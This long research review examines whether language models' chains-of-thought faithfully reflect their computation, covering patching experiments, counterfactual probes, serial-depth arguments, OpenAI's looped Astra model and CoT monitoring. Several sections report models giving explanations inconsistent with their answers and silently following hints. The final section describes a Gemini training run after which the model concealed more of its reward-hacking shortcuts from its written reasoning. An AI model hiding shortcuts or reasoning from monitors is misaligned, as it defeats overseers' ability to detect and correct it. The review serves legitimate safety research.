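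For each question, they then averaged the activations that had worked and subtracted half the average of those that hadn't. Turning the model's activations in this direction raised Llama's accuracy from 46% to 85%, compared with 69% for a full chain-of-thought. They conclude that writing out the chain is not the shortest way to reach the answer. But they had chosen each question's activations by checking which ones produced the correct answer, so the high accuracy is not surprising. Averaging the directions over a whole task brought no improvement. The experiment shows that a trace's activations can carry enough information to steer a direct answer, but not that the model uses the information that way when it reasons.

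### Removing what two runs have in common

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, test traces by removing information instead of inserting it. They compare a run in which the model answers immediately with one in which it answers after a chain-of-thought, and use only questions on which the two answers agree. A *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network, breaks down the activations at the answer into *features*, patterns that ideally each correspond to one concept. Wang and colleagues find the features that are active in both runs, subtract them from the direct run, and calculate

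Δp = probability of the answer before removal − probability after removal

Δp is the drop in probability, so a fall from 0.9 to 0.4 gives a Δp of 0.5. The researchers treat a large drop as evidence that the chain-of-thought is faithful, because the concepts active after the reasoning also support the direct answer.

In five models, removing the shared features lowered the probability far more than removing the same number of randomly chosen features that were active in only one run. The amount of overlap barely predicted the size of the drop. Among cases with above-median overlap, 54% also had an above-median drop, compared with 50% expected by chance. The drop also depended on the layer, and in Llama-3.1-8B it differed by up to 0.3 between neighbouring layers. Some features that affected the answer corresponded to nothing in the written reasoning.

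This is a sound test of whether the shared features matter to the direct answer, but it can't show whether an answer depends on a trace. A model that writes a trace and ignores it would compute its answer from the question in both runs. It would therefore use nearly the same features in both, and removing them would cause a large drop, so its trace would look highly faithful by this measure. Wang and colleagues also removed the features when the model answered after reasoning and found similar drops, but an ignored trace would give that result too. The test also requires the two answers to agree, which excludes the questions on which the trace changed the answer.

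Chen, Plaat and van Stein, in *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, moved features from runs with a chain-of-thought prompt into runs without one. This made the correct answer more likely in Pythia-2.8B, but not reliably in the much smaller Pythia-70M. In the larger model, randomly chosen features often helped more than those that differed most between the runs. The chain-of-thought prompt contained three worked examples, and they replaced values only at the final token, so the experiment doesn't trace the effect of individual steps. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) found some improvement on 32 word problems even when the inserted activations came from a different question. Part of the benefit may therefore come from general preparation for reasoning rather than the content of a particular solution.

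### What remains untested for code

Little of this research concerns code that a model has written itself. In *From Brewing into Resolution*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave models short Python programs in the prompt and asked for the result, a single digit. At each layer, they checked whether a probe could read the answer from the activations. They also moved the activations into a prompt without the program, to test whether the model's remaining layers could produce the answer from them. In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, when both tests succeeded, the probe first succeeded an average of 10.7 layers before the second test did, a gap of more than a third of the model's depth. The probe alone would have suggested that the answer was ready for use at a much earlier layer than it was.

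The other work on code has a similar limit. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* looks for the activations behind a model's judgment of whether a given program is correct, and *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* patches activations while a model processes code that researchers supply. Somov and colleagues studied execution traces that models had written, but they edited the text rather than the models' internal values.

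The missing experiment could use the line that counts integers divisible by exactly one of 3 and 5. A researcher could ask the question once for the integers up to 200 and once for those up to 230, and have the model write the line each time without an interpreter. The researcher would then copy the activations at `231` in the second run to `201` in the first and let the model answer. An answer of 92 would show that the model had used the number in its own code. An answer of 80 would be harder to interpret, as Dalton's failed patches show. If an interpreter ran the line, the patch could not affect the program's output, because Python would still receive `range(1, 201)`.

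## Whether the stated procedure is the one the model follows

Editing a step in a trace, or patching the activations behind it, tests whether one answer depended on that step. A trace usually also describes a method, and a reader may want to know whether the model would use that method on a different question.

Suppose a model counts the integers up to 200 that are divisible by exactly one of 3 and 5. It writes that it added the number of multiples of 3 to the number of multiples of 5, then subtracted twice the number of multiples of 15. Anyone can apply this method to another limit. The *stated procedure* is the method a trace describes, treated as a program that predicts the model's answers to altered questions.

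To test it, a researcher changes the limit in the question, works out what the stated procedure gives, and asks the model. The new limit must be one for which the stated procedure gives a different answer from simply taking two fifths of the limit. Both methods give 80 for a limit of 200 and 92 for 230. For 220, the stated procedure gives 73 + 44 − 2 × 14 = 89, while two fifths is 88.

This test changes the question and has the model write a new trace, to check whether the stated procedure holds from one question to the next. Unlike a known-target edit, which changes the trace but keeps the question the same, it can't show that an answer came from a particular piece of text.

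### Turning a trace into a program

*Detection Is Not Enough* (Hegde, 2026) automated this test for GSM8K's grade-school word problems, using Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023. Software turns each equation in a trace into a line of code. Numbers from the question become variables, results of earlier equations become references to those results, and other numbers stay unchanged.

In one problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each, which earns her (16 − 3 − 4) × 2 = $18. The model began by multiplying the 16 eggs by the 3 she eats, and ended with $82. Its trace becomes this program:

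```python
a = eggs * eaten      # 16 * 3 = 48
b = a - eaten         # 48 - 3 = 45
c = b - baked         # 45 - 4 = 41
answer = price * c    # 2 * 41 = 82
```

The software then changes one quantity, runs the program, and asks the model the altered question once. The probe supports the trace if the model's answer matches the program's, and refutes it otherwise.

| Question | Program's output | Model's answer | Correct answer |
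|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 82 | 82 | 18 |
| Price raised to $5 | 205 | 450 | 45 |
| Eggs raised to 32 | 178 | 72 | 50 |

The results on both altered questions refute the trace, but they don't show what the model did instead. It may have chosen a different plan, or started on the same one and made a new mistake.

A question is suitable for alteration only if the quantity being changed appears exactly once in it and the trace uses that quantity, because changing an unused number would not change the program's output. The new value must also differ from the other numbers in the question and must not introduce fractions or negative results where there were none. Of 1,319 test questions, 937 met these conditions, and for 847 of those the software could also read the model's original answer.

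| Result of the probe | Original answer correct | Original answer wrong | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 146 | 95 | 60.6% |
| Refuted | 122 | 484 | 20.1% |
| All | 268 | 579 | 31.6% |

Hegde built the probe to find wrong answers without an answer key. About two thirds of the model's wrong traces, like the egg trace, contained no false equation, so checking their arithmetic would not have caught them. A detector that looked only for inconsistencies within a trace flagged 12% of the traces with a wrong plan and 18.3% of the correct traces. The probe refuted 81.4% of the traces that had a wrong plan or misread the question, but also 45.5% of the correct ones.

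### What a match or a mismatch shows

In the table, the program matched the model's answer in 241 of 847 cases, or 28%. Hegde treats the mismatches in the other 72% as weak evidence that the model departed from its stated procedure, because the model answered only 28.6% of the altered questions correctly, and a model this unreliable will often fail to match even a good description of its method.

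The 95 wrong traces that the probe supported are failures if the goal is to detect wrong answers. But they did well as descriptions of the model's procedure, because the model apparently made the same mistake again, as the trace predicted.

Hegde also took programs from 1,500 other traces and compared their answers to altered questions with the correct answers. Programs from correct traces were right 77.9% of the time, and programs from wrong traces 7.2%. Hegde infers that when this model reaches the right answer, its trace usually states how it got there. But the comparison did not include the model's own answers to the altered questions, so it supports only the weaker conclusion that correct traces usually describe a method that works.

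Even a match does not show which method the model used, because different methods can give the same answer. With a limit of 220, counting in blocks of 15 also gives 89, so a model that wrote one method and used the other would pass every such test. Hegde uses the program to represent the method written in the trace, and does not claim that the model computes its answers that way internally.

The percentages come from one weak model and one set of problems. A stronger model would probably make fewer new mistakes, so the probe should refute fewer of its correct traces, but Hegde did not test this. Reasoning models often write down a result and then retract it, and the software doesn't distinguish retracted equations from those the model kept. Because the software matches numbers, it can also misread a trace. For example, if a step doubled something for a reason unrelated to money, the software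 would treat that 2 as the price of an egg.

### Predicting newer models from their explanations

Many explanations contain no equations, so no one can run them as code. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had other language models do the predicting. They gave 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, yes-or-no questions such as whether a patient has heart disease, and asked for an answer and an explanation. They then paired each case with a similar one from the same dataset that differed in at most two features. Five predictor models guessed the answer to the second case, with and without the explanation of the first. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

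gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictors are right 80% of the time without explanations and 86% with them, the gain is 0.06 / 0.20 = 30% of the possible improvement. The gain for the 18 models was between 11% and 37%, so their explanations helped. The models' chains-of-thought also helped when predictors read those instead.

Explanations misled every predictor in about 6% of cases for the best models and 15% for the smallest. In one case, a vehicle will kill four men if it continues and four women if it swerves. GPT-5.2 let it continue and explained that, because the numbers were equal, it followed the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, the model chose to swerve. Its choice killed the four men in both versions, so the stated principle at best partly determined the choice.

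A model that answers inconsistently is hard to predict however good its explanations are, which also affected Hegde's refutations. Mayne and colleagues measured this inconsistency by asking two models the same questions many times. A predictor that always knew the most likely answer would have scored 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma-3-27B. The actual scores were about 35% for both, so randomness explains less than half of the shortfall from 100%.

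Explanations may help predict a model's behaviour without revealing much about that particular model. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The gain in predictive accuracy fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, for example from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 models. The researchers emphasise that a model's own explanations were consistently better, which suggests some self-knowledge, but most of the gain was available from any competent explanation of the same answer.

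Training can make traces more predictive, though much of the improvement so far concerns planted hints. Reporting a hint's influence is a much narrower task than describing a method that covers related questions. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) trained models to write traces from which another model could predict their answers to altered questions. When a hint such as a professor's opinion was removed, the predictor's score rose by 35 points. When the change was more general, such as asking for the least instead of the most, accuracy rose by 2 points.

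### Finding the procedure from the errors

Altered questions can also reveal a procedure that the model never stated. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, had an AI agent search for odd behaviour in models' responses and then edit the prompts to find its cause. In one case, a user asked Gemma-3-27B to explain a script containing this JavaScript function:

```javascript
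function randomNum(max, min) {
  return Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min;
}
```

For `randomNum(10, 2)`, the program multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by 10, rounds down to get 0 to 9, and adds 2, so the result is between 2 and 11. Gemma gave the wrong range, typically 2 to 9, in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed `max` and `min` to `a` and `b`, which doesn't change the calculation, the error appeared in only 1 of 30 responses.

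The names would not have affected a model that worked through the arithmetic. Gemma seems to have relied on what functions with a `max` and a `min` usually do, much as other models predicted the output of familiar programs without simulating them. The repeated result is stronger evidence of this than a single mismatch, because a one-off mistake would be unlikely to disappear so completely when the names changed.

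### Writing a rule and applying it

A model can fail to follow a procedure it has stated correctly. An early demonstration was *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling* (Qiu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), which tested whether GPT-4 could write the rule behind a few examples. In one set of tasks, MiniSCAN, GPT-4 saw 14 commands in an invented language, with their translations into sequences of actions, and wrote a grammar to produce the translations. Ordinary software then applied the grammar to new commands. With three rounds of revision and five candidate grammars per round, 85% of GPT-4's grammars translated every new command correctly.

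Software that applied GPT-4's grammars translated every command correctly in over 80% of tasks, but GPT-4 did so in almost none when it applied the same grammars itself. When GPT-4 answered directly, without writing a grammar, it translated 61.7% of the commands correctly but never got a whole task right. Qiu and colleagues suspect that it reached some of those correct translations without the expected computation.

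More recent models show a related gap. In *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs*, Singhal, Mishra and colleagues (2026) gave models 200 strings of 100 characters, each labelled yes or no according to a hidden rule. In the direct condition, the model saw all the examples and labelled new strings. In the program condition, it saw half of them and wrote up to five Python programs. The researchers ran these on the other half and kept the one with the fewest errors. The table shows GPT-5-Thinking's accuracy, with and without tools such as an interpreter, on five of the rules, where guessing would score about 50%.

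| Hidden rule | Direct, no tools | Program, no tools | Direct, with tools | Program, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of all the 1s (odd or even) | 82% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Parity of the 1s at ten unknown positions | 47% | 50% | 79% | 100% |
| Reads the same backwards | 79% | 50% | 91% | 100% |
| Two kinds of brackets match up | 57% | 80% | 59% | 100% |
| Is a prime number | 55% | 53% | 62% | 100% |

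With tools, GPT-5-Thinking found a perfect program for each of these rules, but when it had to supply the labels itself, it was right only 59% of the time on brackets and 62% on primes. So a model's ability to write a correct program for a task is poor evidence that it uses an equivalent procedure when it answers directly. However, the programs and the labels came from separate requests. The model had not stated a rule before giving the labels, so unlike GPT-4, it was not failing to follow its own stated rule.

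Without tools, the programs for primes and ten-position parity did no better than guessing, so writing a program was not enough by itself. Singhal and colleagues attribute much of the advantage to running candidate programs, examining the failures and revising the code.

For palindromes, GPT-5-Thinking without tools did much better when it answered directly than when it used the program it wrote. A model's direct answers can therefore reflect something that its stated rule leaves out. Lee, Koo and colleagues (2025) use this in *Program Synthesis via Test-Time Transduction*. They have a model write several programs that fit the given examples. When the programs disagree about an unusual new input, another model call picks the most plausible output, and the programs that gave a different one are discarded. On four sets of tasks, this was more accurate than choosing programs by the examples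 alone.

Giving a model a rule does not ensure that it follows the rule. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge to Meaning* (2026) describes a test in which Llama-3.1-70B had to decide whether all the numbers in a sequence were positive. The prompt told it to assume that they were, scan from left to right, and switch to "false" at the first exception. These instructions improved accuracy on short and medium sequences, but it still collapsed on longer ones. A trace that repeats such a rule may describe how the model handles ten numbers but not how it handles several hundred.

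A model can also succeed at a task while stating a wrong rule. In *Guessing Without Momentum*, Aioanei, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) studied a Qwen model playing games whose rules it had to discover. In one game, the player reaches a goal that opens only for a key of the right shape, colour and orientation. The model stepped on a white plus sign, which turned the key so that it matched. It wrote that it had collected the plus, walked to the goal, and got in. The goal would have opened whether or not the plus had been collected, so getting in could not show that the model's account was false. Several model calls later, the model wrote that the plus had never been collected. Stepping on the plus again would have shown this immediately.

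### How Claude adds 36 and 59

All these tests compare a description with a model's behaviour, but a model can give a description that correctly predicts its answers and still misdescribes how it computes them. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) contains the best-known example. It breaks down Claude 3.5 Haiku's activations into features and traces which features influenced which others as the model answered simple questions.

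"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports that the model computes 36 + 59 along two parallel paths. One adds something near 36 to something near 60 and gets a result near 92. The other finds only the last digit, using a stored association between numbers ending in 6 and 9 and a sum ending in 5. Combining the two results gives 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and add the tens. Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain sums from explanations written by people but had to develop its own way of doing them internally.

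The researchers tested the last-digit path using the feature for adding last digits 6 and 9, which is also active when Claude completes the year in certain journal citations. When they replaced it with the feature for 9 and 9, the year changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected. But their method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts, and some of what it shows may be an artefact of the tools. Claude gave its explanation after the answer, in a separate reply, so the example shows that a model can describe its arithmetic wrongly, but not that it can disregard written steps when it answers.

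In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a helix, and proposed that the models add by rotating it. Neither this method nor the one Anthropic describes resembles carrying digits. The two accounts need not conflict, since the first describes how a model stores numbers and Anthropic's describes what the model's paths contribute.

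The altered-question probe would probably not detect the difference. If 59 were changed to 79, both carrying and the two paths would give 115, provided the paths worked properly. The methods give different answers only where one of them fails. *The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, 2025) describes such a failure. A model that writes a sum from left to right has to produce the early digits before it reaches the later ones, and the models accounted for carries from only one digit ahead.

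A model with this limitation gets the first digit of 147 + 255 = 402 wrong. It adds 1 and 2, then checks only the tens for a carry. Since 4 + 5 = 9 produces no carry by itself, the model writes 3. The correct digit is 4, because 7 + 5 = 12 carries 1 into the tens, which makes the tens carry 1 into the hundreds. The school method never makes this error, so if a model's explanation describes carrying digits but the model repeatedly gets sums of this kind wrong, its mistakes are evidence against the explanation.

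### Levels of description

Claude's explanation of how it added two numbers was wrong, but a trace containing the sum is not necessarily misleading. Suppose a model counting certain integers up to 200 writes 66 + 40 = 106, then 106 − 26 = 80. A reader could take this trace to support three separate claims.

| Claim | How to test it |
|---|---|
| The answer 80 uses the written 106 | Change 106 to 107 in the trace and see whether the answer becomes 81 |
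| The model uses this method for other limits | Change 200 to 220 in the question and see whether the answer becomes 89 |
| The model adds 66 and 40 by carrying digits | Examine and change its activations, or look for errors that carrying would not produce |

A model can rely on a written step even if it produced the number in that step by a process no one would guess from the text. For example, it may compute 106 using one path for the approximate size and another for the last digit, write the number down, and then subtract 26 from what it wrote. The trace is then accurate about which results the model used but doesn't specify how the model obtained them. It would be inaccurate only if it also said that the model had carried digits.

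A model's written steps can describe its procedure in more or less detail. Nye and colleagues trained models to add numbers using a scratchpad, writing out each digit and carry, so the written carries can be part of the computation. The model still has to add single digits internally, by a process the scratchpad doesn't describe.

The line `66 + 40` in Python is a good description of what the computer does, even though the processor adds in binary, because Python guarantees that the lower level will produce the sum. Nothing guarantees that a language model's internal computation will do the same. If it misses a carry, a trace that lists the steps correctly will predict the wrong output for that step.

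A model can also use its written steps to compute an answer even though its stated method doesn't predict its answers for other inputs. In the egg problem, the model may well have multiplied its written 41 by 2 to get 82, although its method did not predict its answer when the price was $5. The opposite seems to have been common for Qwen3-235B, which usually kept its answer when Somov and colleagues edited its execution trace. A trace that adds 1 and then doubles would still predict the model's answers for other inputs, because the Python function does the same.

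Knowing more about a model's activations doesn't necessarily help predict its behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues gave AI agents a model's transcript and asked whether a particular edit to the prompt would change what the model did. Some agents could also use one of three tools that describe the model's activations in words or as lists of features. None of the tools improved the predictions for either of the two models tested. The descriptions usually included both the concept that the edit changed and the behaviour in question, but hardly ever connected the two. When an edit did change the behaviour, the tool that writes free-form descriptions stated the causal link in only 0.6% of cases.

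## Whether hard problems force the working into the text

Models could answer many of the questions in these experiments without writing anything first, and their traces often made little difference. On harder problems, the design of the transformer may force a model to write its working down. Korbak and colleagues made this argument in 2025, and it is the strongest general reason for reading a trace as part of the computation. It has three premises:

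1. One forward pass can carry out only a limited number of steps that depend on one another.
2. Some tasks need more dependent steps than that.
3. A model can carry a result into further steps only by writing it as a token.

If all three are true, a model that solves such a task must have passed some intermediate results through the text. *Serial depth* is the number of steps that must happen one after another because each needs the result of the one before.

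### Tracking a ball under cups

Suppose five cups stand in a row, with a ball under the cup in position 1. Someone swaps the cups in positions 1 and 3, then 3 and 5, then 2 and 4, then 5 and 2. The ball moves to position 3, then to 5, stays there during the third swap, and ends in position 2. Tasks like this, in which a model has to follow a situation through a series of changes, are called *state tracking*.

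If a model writes the ball's position after each swap, each forward pass only has to read the last position and apply one more swap, so a thousand swaps require a longer trace but no deeper computation. A model that answers immediately has to compute the final position within its layers, and it has the same number of layers for a thousand swaps as for four.

The computer scientists William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved theorems that formalise this intuition. According to the summary in *Can Latent Reasoning Drive LLM Outputs Without a Trace?* (Ashuach, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026), a transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot solve inherently serial problems, such as state tracking, once the input is long enough, but it can solve tasks of any depth if it can write a long enough chain of intermediate results.

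These theorems treat a transformer as a circuit, a network of simple operations. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) point out in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* that such results describe what happens as inputs grow without limit. The claim that some solvable problems require deep circuits also rests on widely believed conjectures.

For inputs of ordinary length, the theorems may rule out very little. A model can process the swaps in parallel. It can work out the combined effect of swaps 1 and 2 on all five cups while it does the same for swaps 3 and 4, and then combine the two results. Each round halves the number of pieces, so a thousand swaps take ten rounds (2¹⁰ = 1,024). The number of rounds still grows with the number of swaps, so any fixed number of layers is eventually too few, though possibly only when the input is enormous.

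Brown-Cohen and colleagues also measured the depth of real models. They counted the longest chain of operations, each with at most two inputs, that a model can carry out between one readable token and the next. Adding eight numbers has a depth of three, since the model can add them in pairs. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, they calculated an upper limit of

11,322 + 20 · log₂ T

where T is the number of tokens in the text. At the model's maximum length, the total is 11,662, so even a very long text adds little depth. But one step of reasoning may take hundreds of these operations, and the count doesn't show how many swaps Gemma could follow without writing.

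### Clues that take work to decode

If the argument is right, a model should be able to use an easy hint without mentioning it in its chain of thought, but should have to write out the working for a hint that takes many steps to decode. The hints in Anthropic's tests were all easy, such as a remark that a professor favours option A, which needs no working.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, tested models with harder clues. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) used 131 clues, ranging from plain statements of the answer to small puzzles. One was a note in a software log that gave the answer as the length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002. The phrase has 54 characters, so the answer is 4,056.

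The clues accompanied mathematics questions that a model had failed in all ten attempts without help. Each answer was an integer and the questions were not multiple choice, so a model that answered correctly had almost certainly used the clue. METR also estimated how likely each model was to decode each clue when it had to answer immediately. It classified a clue as trivial for a model if this probability was at least 99%, and as requiring a chain-of-thought if the probability was at most 1%. The three clues that METR took from Anthropic were trivial for every model.

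Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3-235B produced 21,272 traces with clues that required a chain-of-thought. The models plausibly left out both the steps and any mention of the clue in only three of these traces.

This standard is looser than the one in the earlier hint tests. If the clue reads "7 + 8 * 2", a trace would pass even if the model falsely wrote that it had dreamt of multiplying 8 by 2 and then added 7, because the trace contains the calculation. When METR required models to acknowledge the clue in the trace, they were unreliable even with complex clues, though they usually wrote out the working.

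Part of the result follows from METR's choice of clues, which the models could not decode without writing. The experiment also showed that the writing was readable. The models could have used the extra tokens as filler, like a row of dots, or written in a private code, but a language model acting as judge nearly always found the steps in ordinary words.

METR also had to write an unusual prompt to make the models use the clues, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet normally ignored many of them more than 85% of the time. METR acknowledges that the prompt may also have made the models mention the clues more often.

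In a second test, OpenAI's o3 was given only the question, the trace and the answer, and had to decide whether the model had used a clue. It recognised 99.3% of the cases with a clue and correctly found no clue use in 96.2% of those without one. It still recognised about 99% of cases with trivial clues, which the models could have used without writing out any working, so serial depth can't explain its success. Perhaps a correct answer to a very hard problem looks suspicious when nothing in the trace leads up to it.

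### The same comparison on newer models

In *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, Dhoot (2026) repeated a related experiment that Emmons and colleagues had run on Google's Gemini models. Dhoot tested 11 models from six families, including GPT-5.5. For each model, Dhoot chose 60 multiple-choice questions that the model had answered correctly in at least two of four attempts, and added a hint to each that pointed to a wrong option.

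A simple hint named the option, while a complex one required a calculation. For example, one calculation was to count A as 0, B as 1 and so on, then find the remainder when X + D is divided by 4. X is 23 and D is 3, so the sum is 26 and the remainder is 2, which stands for C.

With simple hints, every model silently chose the wrong option more often than without a hint. The increase was 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and 38 for GPT-5.5. With complex hints, the largest increase was 5 points, for Qwen3-32B. Models that did follow a complex hint worked it out in their traces.

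The low figures for complex hints don't show that the models were unable to decode them silently. As Dhoot points out, the models may just have been less inclined to follow a hint that took effort. They could usually answer these questions without a hint.

Dhoot therefore measured the need for text directly, by subtracting a model's accuracy at decoding a hint immediately from its accuracy with a chain-of-thought. The result depended on the model as well as the task. Most models had to write something to find the remainder when a product such as 381 × 350 is divided by 4, but Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 didn't. The problem can be solved without multiplying the full numbers. When divided by 4, 381 leaves 1 and 350 leaves 2, so the answer is 1 × 2 = 2, and getting it right doesn't show that a model can multiply long numbers internally. Counting the integers in a range that are divisible by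 exactly one of 3 and 5 can also look hard, but it has a short solution that doesn't require a loop.

The models also wrote out working that they could have done silently. For every combination of model and task, they mentioned at least 70% of the hints they followed, and this share had little to do with whether they needed to write out their working. When a model shows its working on a hard problem, that is therefore weak evidence that it needed to. It may do so out of habit, and Dhoot warns that such a habit could disappear if developers trained models against monitors.

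### How many steps fit into one pass

The argument would be more useful if researchers knew how many steps a model can take before it has to write. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) measured this in *The Depth Ceiling* with a simple puzzle. Several branches of equal length lead away from a central point. The model sees a shuffled list of the connections and the name of one branch's end point, and must immediately name the first point on that branch. It has to trace the branch back from the end, one connection at a time.

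*The Depth Ceiling* trained each model only on final answers, with branches of a single length, so it could not learn short paths first and build on them. The table shows the longest paths that models handled better than chance, along with an earlier result by Saparov and colleagues that the paper cites.

| Model | How it learned the task | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Small transformer with 8 layers | Final answers, one length | 3 |
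| Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o | Final answers, one length | 5 |
| The best of these larger models, tested on longer paths than in training | Final answers, one length | 8 |
| GPT-5.4, with its reasoning switched off | Examples in the prompt | 7 |
| Small transformers (Saparov and colleagues) | Short and long paths mixed | At least 15 |
| Models that wrote out the path | Written steps | 20 |

Models trained directly on paths of six, seven or eight steps never did better than guessing, although models trained on shorter paths could handle some of those lengths. The models had enough layers for the computation, but training on final answers alone did not teach them to do it. The much higher figure for mixed training supports this conclusion. When models could write out the path, they learned to solve 20-step puzzles, the longest in the study, in 20 training updates.

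Xu and colleagues see the low limits as encouraging for anyone who relies on chains-of-thought, since ordinary training resembles training on final answers more than it resembles a carefully mixed course of exercises. Their view is reasonable for the models they tested, but the figures understate what models can do. In November 2026, Ashuach and colleagues reported training models whose answers came from internal multi-step computation that was absent from their written reasoning.

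One forward pass still has limited depth, so the first premise holds. But nobody can infer the limit from a model's failures, because the same model might carry out more sequential steps in one pass after different training. To conclude that a particular task forced a particular model to write out its working, a reader has to test that model on that task without letting it write any.

### Models that reuse their layers

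In September 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, uses *recurrent depth*. A model with this design, also called a looped transformer, sends its activations through the same block of layers more than once before it produces a token. Raschka's example is Nanbeige4.2-3B, which runs its 22 layers twice and so works like a 44-layer model.

In a looped transformer, a result from a late layer can return to an early one without passing through a written token. This contradicts the third premise as stated, but how much it weakens the argument depends on the number of loops.

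OpenAI's Astra is a looped transformer that still writes chains-of-thought. Looping adds hidden steps behind each token, but the model still writes tokens and reads them back in. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model…*, describes looped transformers as producing no readable text except the final answer, which isn't true of Astra.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, explain how to calculate the depth of different designs. For a looped transformer, they multiply the depth of one loop by the number of loops. In *latent reasoning*, a model feeds its activations back in as the next input instead of a word, and they multiply the depth of one pass by the number of such steps. Applied to an imaginary model with 60 layers, this gives:

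| Design | Layers in a row without readable text |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 60 |
| Same layers looped twice | 120 |
| Latent reasoning for 1,000 steps | 60,000 |

Running a 60-layer model's layers twice per token allows no more hidden work than an ordinary 120-layer model does. The hidden work per token doubles, but long calculations still have to pass through the text. With latent reasoning, the model can keep computing without writing text, so limited serial depth no longer forces the working into the text.

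OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said in response to the report that the depth of the company's current models, including Astra, "is within a factor of two of GPT-4". Kahn reported that Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers said they had limited looping to keep the model's reasoning legible.

If so, Astra is much closer to the second row of the table than to the third. But GPT-4 dates from 2023, and the statement doesn't compare Astra with its immediate predecessors. Sheffield and colleagues think those models may have been as shallow as GPT-4 or somewhat shallower, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as they were.

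The statement also leaves open whether OpenAI could easily increase the number of loops later. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* (2026) quotes the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who worries that the number of loops may be adjustable and that OpenAI has set it low for now. The post's guess is that Astra uses three or four loops. Huginn, a much smaller research model, has run with 64, but it is unclear whether so many would be practical in a large model.

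### What Astra can do without writing

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a large increase in what the model can do without a chain-of-thought. The UK government's AI Security Institute measured this with competition mathematics problems. It estimated the problem length, in minutes of human work, at which a model succeeds half the time without writing any working. The estimate was 3.6 minutes for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.9 minutes for Astra. The institute cautions that Astra's figure may be too high if its training data contained some of the problems.

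More depth could explain an increase of this size. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* cites a rough finding from open models that having 1.3 times as many layers doubles this time. Going from 3.6 to 30.9 minutes is about three doublings, which by that estimate would take about 2.2 (1.3³) times as many layers. Sheffield and colleagues consider an increase of that size possible. But the finding has several confounders, and running the same layers again probably helps less than adding new ones. Training or model size could also be responsible, and OpenAI has not published enough about Astra to tell.

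Whatever the cause, the second premise now holds for fewer problems. Astra may be able to silently solve a competition problem that GPT-5.6 Sol could solve only by writing out its working, so evidence that one model needs a trace for a task doesn't show that a newer model does.

### What the text has to contain

Even when a problem is too hard for a model to solve without writing something down, the model doesn't have to write every step. Suppose the cups are swapped 20 times and a model can follow five swaps in one pass. It needs to write the ball's position only after swaps 5, 10 and 15. A model that can follow ten swaps needs to write it only once, after swap 10. Both models would need what they wrote to find the ball, but most of the steps would be missing from the text.

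The model could also write the positions in a private code, like the program that adds 10 to each Catalan number. Limited depth forces the model to put the information in the text, but whether people can read it depends on how the model was trained.

In their measure of depth, Sheffield and colleagues count text as readable if the model first learned to imitate human writing, even if later training has garbled its chain-of-thought. They can therefore calculate a design's depth before anyone trains the model, but the rule also allows a model with low depth to write an incomprehensible trace.

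For some designs, a model's hidden depth depends almost entirely on whether its intermediate text counts as readable. Google's DiffusionGemma model produces text by revising it over several rounds. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) calculated that its hidden depth is 28.6 times that of the corresponding ordinary model if the intermediate text is unreadable, but only 1.1 times if it is readable.

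Astra's traces have become shorter and more compressed. OpenAI found that they often omit or weaken the evidence a monitor needs, and that they are empty or nearly empty more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The UK AI Security Institute could generally understand Astra's reasoning but found more phrases unclear.

Most of the difference between the two models disappeared when OpenAI compared traces of similar length, so brevity was the main problem, though not the only one. In one set of health questions, a change to the prompt shifted Astra's answers, but the reasons in its traces looked unrelated to the change. As the earlier hint tests showed, even a long trace that includes working the model needed can leave out something that influenced the answer.

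### A penalty that reached the reasoning

Developers can also accidentally change what a model writes. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for *reward hacking* (earning the reward without doing the task properly) was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning as well.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the figures from Google's safety report. During training, terms related to such shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

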